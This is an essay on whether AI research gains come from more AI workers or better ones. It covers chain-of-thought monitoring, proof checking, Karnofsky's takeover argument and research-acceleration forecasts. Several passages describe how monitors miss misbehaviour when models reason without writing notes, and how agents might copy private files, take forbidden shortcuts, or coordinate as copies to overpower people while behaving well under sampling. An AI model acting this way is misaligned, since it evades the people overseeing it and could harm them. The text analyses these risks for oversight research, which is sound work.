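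So far, single models have also left a record of their thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much thinking in one step of computation. To solve a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back before the next step, like someone doing sums on paper. These notes, called the chain of thought, don't record everything that happens inside the model, but developers have used them to catch models misbehaving.

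*Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor does better when it can read these notes than when it sees only the model's actions. Longer notes are typically easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power. So a developer who makes up for a less capable model with more thinking time may get a better record to check.

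*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, warned that monitors reading a model's written reasoning miss some misbehaviour, and that this reasoning may be a fragile source of evidence. By late 2026 there was good reason to take the warning seriously. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) found that lower pretraining loss and some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers called these measures imperfect, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

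draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between loss and unwritten reasoning. A useful measure here is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary, gives the post's estimate for OpenAI's internal model as 25 minutes without visible reasoning, with a range of 15 to 50. If the trend continues, models will do hour-long tasks this way by 2027. These figures are second-hand, and the range is wide. But even 15 minutes is longer than a turn in Ought's relay, so a model could do a whole turn's work without leaving a note for anyone to check.

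The correlation doesn't prove that lower loss is the cause, since newer models differ in many other ways. Architecture, for example, could matter a lot. Hashim describes a report that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its thinking before it has to write. Pachocki replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that it still has to write down much of its reasoning. But OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's notes revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

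If lower loss causes more unwritten reasoning, the recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain describe could leave less time to develop other ways of monitoring models. It also strengthens the case for the limits on loss that Kaplan discusses, under which developers would wait for progress in monitoring. But architecture can also increase unwritten reasoning, so limiting loss alone wouldn't stop it.

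Training can make the notes more useful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their final output. This made all three models they tried it on easier to monitor, after other training had made those models' notes less revealing. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it avoids directly teaching a model to fool one. The result is promising, but a model with more informative notes can still think without them, so a checker still has to worry about tasks short enough for the model to do without writing anything down.

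### Proofs that a computer checks

The distinction between quality and number matters much less for proofs in Lean. Every step goes through the same check, whether it is brilliant or tedious and whether one mind or thousands of agents wrote it. The Fermat agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 18 working years to read at ten seconds a line. A computer checked them instead, which didn't require understanding why the argument worked.

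People still have to check that the theorem states what they wanted to know. For instance, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and someone who overlooked that condition could draw the wrong conclusion from a valid proof. But a theorem and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people have much less to read.

Most work has no equivalent of a theorem to check. A programmer can prove that a program never reads outside its own memory, but no one can state "this research plan is wise" precisely enough to prove it. Even where a proof is possible, it covers only the finished product. An agent that wrote a flawless proof might have copied private files while working, and checking the proof in Lean would not reveal that.

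### Danger from numbers alone

Work that people can follow can still be dangerous. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no more intelligent than people could overpower humanity if enough of them worked together. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money, buy more computers and recruit human allies without using any idea beyond human understanding.

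The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing goes into training. Suppose developers train a model on 15 trillion tokens, and training takes about three times as much computing per token as running the model does. The same computing could then produce 45 trillion tokens, enough to run about 36,000 copies for a year at 40 tokens a second each. Karnofsky assumed a much larger training run in his estimate. But companies can use more computing to run a model than they used to train it, and they have a commercial reason to run as many useful copies as they can.

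His argument also depends on the copies conspiring against people, and human conspirators find it hard to cooperate. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of reporting a plot, the plot stays secret only 37% of the time. Copies of one model may all make the same choice, so adding more of them might not make a plot more likely to leak. They might not have to discuss it if each can work out what the others will do.

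Shared tendencies can also help the checkers. If every copy sometimes takes a forbidden shortcut, flawed pieces will be common, and checkers who read a random 10% of the work will almost certainly find some. Sampling won't help if the copies behave well until they all recognize the same opportunity.

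## What the answer means for forecasts of AI progress

A company whose model can do AI research could soon have thousands of times as many researchers as it has now. To forecast what happens next, someone has to estimate how much a larger, faster or better staff speeds up research. Economists usually start from this equation:

new ideas per year = c × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the knowledge that already exists, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they find each year. It is lower if they repeat one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. It is positive if existing ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if earlier researchers have used up the easy discoveries.

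| λ | Pace with 1,000 times as many researchers | Increase in staff needed for ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times | 2,154 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 22 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10 times |

Thinking faster doesn't cause this crowding. If everyone thinks ten times as fast and never has to wait, they do ten years' work in one, whatever λ is. When λ is 0.5, matching that pace would take 100 times as many researchers. The equation has no term for quality, so economists usually count a better researcher as several ordinary ones. This assumes the numbers view, because a large enough staff can then reach any pace as long as λ is above zero.

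### How little the data say about λ

Published values of λ vary widely. In 1993, the economist Samuel Kortum collected patent studies that put it between about 0.1 and 0.6. Bloom and colleagues assumed a value of 1 in their main results on falling research productivity and checked those results with 0.75.

Past growth figures can suggest how much extra researchers will eventually add to a field's knowledge, but not how soon, because different pairs of λ and φ fit the same history. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and knowledge grows steadily by 1%. The equation then requires λ × 4% to equal (1 − φ) × 1%, which is true if λ is 1 and φ is −3, or if λ is 0.5 and φ is −1. If the number of researchers suddenly rose 1,000-fold, progress would at first be 1,000 times as fast with the first pair and 32 times as fast with the second. With either pair, the field would eventually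 have about 5.6 times as much knowledge as it would otherwise have had.

### When better AI means more researchers

AI adds a feedback loop, because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms further. If L grows in proportion to A, the flow of new ideas is proportional to A^(λ + φ). Each doubling of A then takes less time than the one before if λ + φ is above 1, or equivalently r = λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. Forecasters call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion because it needs no extra chips.

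Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled it for the research organization Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their central guess for r was 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates depend most on r, because progress doesn't accelerate if r is below 1. They also depend on how much the first automated researchers speed up research and on how far algorithms can improve before they reach a limit.

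r can be estimated, at least roughly, from growth figures, but the speed of the explosion also depends on λ. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last when λ is 1, but only 6% less when λ is 0.5. If the first doubling takes six months, algorithms would reach their limit within about four and a half years when λ is 1, and within about nine years when it is 0.5.

The analysis so far treats λ as constant. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds that implausible for very large workforces. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In his model, useful research effort depends on the number of researchers or on "parallelization technology", whichever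 is scarcer. This technology includes any tool for dividing up work and combining the results, such as the software that runs teams of agents.

If parallelization technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the explosion goes ahead as in the usual models. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the algorithms improve, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly than the algorithms, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects copies of an AI to be much easier to coordinate than people, but he sees this as one large but limited gain. He suggests that even a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, because copies share their biases.

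### Coding labour and research taste

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers the quality of an AI's research judgement a much more natural unit. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore separates coding from "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better research taste helps it choose better ones.

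AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario, also separated number, speed and quality. It defined a superhuman coder as an AI that would help a company as much as if the company had 30 copies of each of its coders, all working 30 times as fast and as good as its best coder.

In the newer model, AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then matches the research taste of its best researcher, and then improves itself. Further gains in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest explosions usually require taste to improve quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even without extra chips or better coding. This happened in 38% of simulations that used the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last if only taste improved.

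According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the forecast date for full coding automation could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one setting alone, whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. After that date, the most important input is how quickly taste improves, which explains most of the difference between the new model and the faster explosion in AI 2027. This input is also one of the roughest, because the group estimated it from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures.

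### A slow company and an automated one

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, avoid equations by comparing three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | nobody above today's median | like today's staff | all world-class |
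| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one year. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp could use a tenth of its year or less to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He thinks AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would get very little done, but that automation wouldn't help much, has to explain why the two cases differ.

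The workforce grows fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. If λ is 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, the extra workers make progress only about three times as fast at each step. The rest of the gain has to come from speed and quality, which the comparison doesn't separate. If progress depended only on thinking, a 50-fold increase in thinking speed would alone make it 50 times as fast. A guess of 20 therefore already allows for a lot of waiting for experiments.

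The comparison assumes that adding labour speeds up progress about as much as removing it slows progress down. We can test this with two simple formulas, in which T is the amount of thinking and E is the amount of computing for experiments, both equal to 1 at NormalCorp. If the pace of progress is √(T × E), 50 times as much thinking makes progress about seven times as fast, and a fiftieth as much makes it about seven times slower, so the assumption holds. If thinking and computing are instead poor substitutes for each other, and the pace is 2/(1/T + 1/E), a fiftieth as much thinking makes progress about 26 times slower, while 50 times as much makes it only about twice as fast. SlowCorp would then get very little done, but automation would still speed up progress much less than the comparison suggests.

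Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this objection with wheat farming. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but one with a hundred times as much gains little. They doubt that AI research works this way, since the computing behind it has grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without either computing or labour becoming useless. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than we do and whose best researchers are as good as our average ones. To these aliens, our companies would look nearly automated. Unless we know that the returns to labour fall off just at our level, we have no more reason than the aliens would to expect only a small gain from faster and better researchers.

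The aliens example is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human speed is special. The history of computing is less convincing, because models grew along with computing power. If what matters is how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best models, that number has grown far less than ten-million-fold.

Companies may also have already balanced staff against chips, hiring until another researcher was worth no more than the computing the same money would buy. Greenblatt answers that they can't buy much faster or much better employees at any price. He is right about speed and quality, but companies can choose how many people to hire. So the assumption of equal steps looks weakest for the number of workers, where the comparison relies on it least.

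### When experiments set the pace

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month and one in 20 leads to an improvement. The company gets five improvements a month. Ten times as many equally able researchers can propose more experiments, but the chips still run only 100. Researchers who choose well enough that one experiment in five works would get 20 improvements from the same chips. Claude Opus 5.5 gained its lead over human experts in TasteVal by choosing experiments better.

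Choosing experiments better has a limit too. If every experiment worked, the company would get 100 improvements a month, 20 times as many as before. To go further, its researchers would have to think of more valuable experiments. Adding ordinary workers would still help a little, since they can look for bugs before a run starts or try ideas on smaller models first.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace computing. Their main analysis found that it could, fairly easily, so a huge AI workforce might speed up research without more chips. But experiments near the frontier get more expensive as the best models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they found that labour and computing were complements, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

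The same data therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill confirmed in an online discussion that the study assumes all labour is equal in skill and speed. Even the pessimistic result therefore suggests only that adding more researchers of the same kind would leave them short of computing power. More capable researchers might still get more from each experiment.

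### What a genius is worth

Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that we should ask how much being smarter helps with a task, and on what timescale. *Genius on Demand* (2025), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, models this. In the model, questions lie along a line, and people already know the answers at some points. Routine workers guess an answer from the known ones nearby, with less certainty the further away those are. Geniuses can find new answers, at a cost that also rises with distance.

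When geniuses are scarce, they do the most good at the edges of a field, not in the gaps between known answers. Once AI geniuses are plentiful, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is largest. Routine workers may have nothing left to do if AI becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius.

In this model, the number of routine workers needed to match a genius rises as problems get further from known answers. One routine worker may be almost as good as a genius on a problem close to a known answer, but a million would be no help on a problem far from any. That last result depends on the model's assumption that routine workers can't create new knowledge. The model therefore isn't evidence for the quality view, though it does show what that view would mean for the economy.

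Outside AI research, other bottlenecks may matter more than the supply of clever researchers. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of productivity growth to investment in more capital, such as machines and buildings, and only about a tenth to private research. Much research also needs laboratories and equipment, and a drug company with a thousand AI geniuses would still have to wait for its trial results.

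### The record up to November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) cautioned that time horizons don't measure how long an AI can work by itself, and that the estimates are imprecise. For example, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

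The trend can be used to estimate roughly how many attempts an older model needs to match one attempt by a newer model. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, so that doubling the task's length squares the model's chance of success. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a year-old model has about a tenth of the newest one's horizon. On a task that the newest model completes half the time, the old one succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts. The table shows how many independent attempts give an older model an even chance of success, if a perfect verifier checks only the finished work.

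| Age of the older model | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 |
| 1 year | 750 |
| 18 months | 3 billion |
| 2 years | more than 10^30 |

If a verifier can check the work in pieces as long as the two-year-old model's horizon, each piece takes two attempts on average, and the whole task takes only about 200 short attempts. So the same trend fits the quality view when people can check the work only at the end, and the numbers view when they can divide it and check each piece. These figures are only illustrations, because real mistakes aren't spread so evenly and the old model may be unable to do some tasks at all.

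OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, all without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but it based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

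In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. That doesn't make them 45 times as productive. When the figure was eight times, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to calculate that a researcher who had spent half their time coding would produce 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much output. The same formula gives 6.7 for 45 times as much code. Both results assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

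Progress has sped up less. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

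Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If so, the pace of progress less than doubled while the amount of code grew 45-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.14. The periods don't match exactly, and some of the code may be padding. Still, we would expect this result if experiments, or judgement about which ones to run, limit research more than a shortage of programmers does.

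Judgement seems to be a weak point for AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models on such work, because no program can check the answers.

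The speed-up still surprised forecasters. Even the most aggressive settings of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues now all expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match METR's figure. A simple extrapolation from staff's own estimates of their productivity gains gives mid-2028.

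In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. These forecasts rely heavily on one company's figures. A model that failed to predict an acceleration this large may also overestimate or underestimate future progress.

### What each view predicts next

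On the numbers view, progress should rise with the amount of AI labour. A company that runs ten times as many copies of the same model, and organizes them well, should do research noticeably faster before any better model arrives. If several companies did this and the pace between new models hardly changed, that would count against the numbers view, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments explained it.

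If the quality view is right, research will speed up mainly when a better model arrives, even if the company runs no more copies of it than it ran of the old one. Weak judgement will also hold automation back until models improve at it. If progress at the leading companies rose to four or five times the old rate while models still couldn't design a useful evaluation, that would count heavily against the quality view, at least as a view about AI research. Research has already sped up while models' judgement is still weak, which is some evidence that a lot of ordinary work can produce substantial progress.

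A large speed advantage should instead accelerate mathematics and programming much more than research that has to wait for long training runs.

Company records are a poor test of these predictions, because companies add agents, chips and better models at the same time. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. A developer could run this test with an old model and a new one, which would give an exchange rate between the two as well as λ. It could also test each group twice, once with a fixed amount of computing for experiments and once with an amount that grows with the group. If 1,000 old copies did better than 100 only when they had more computing, the computing available for experiments would be the limit. If they did no better even with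 more computing, they would be short of ideas or badly organized, and giving them the new model's plan would help to show which.
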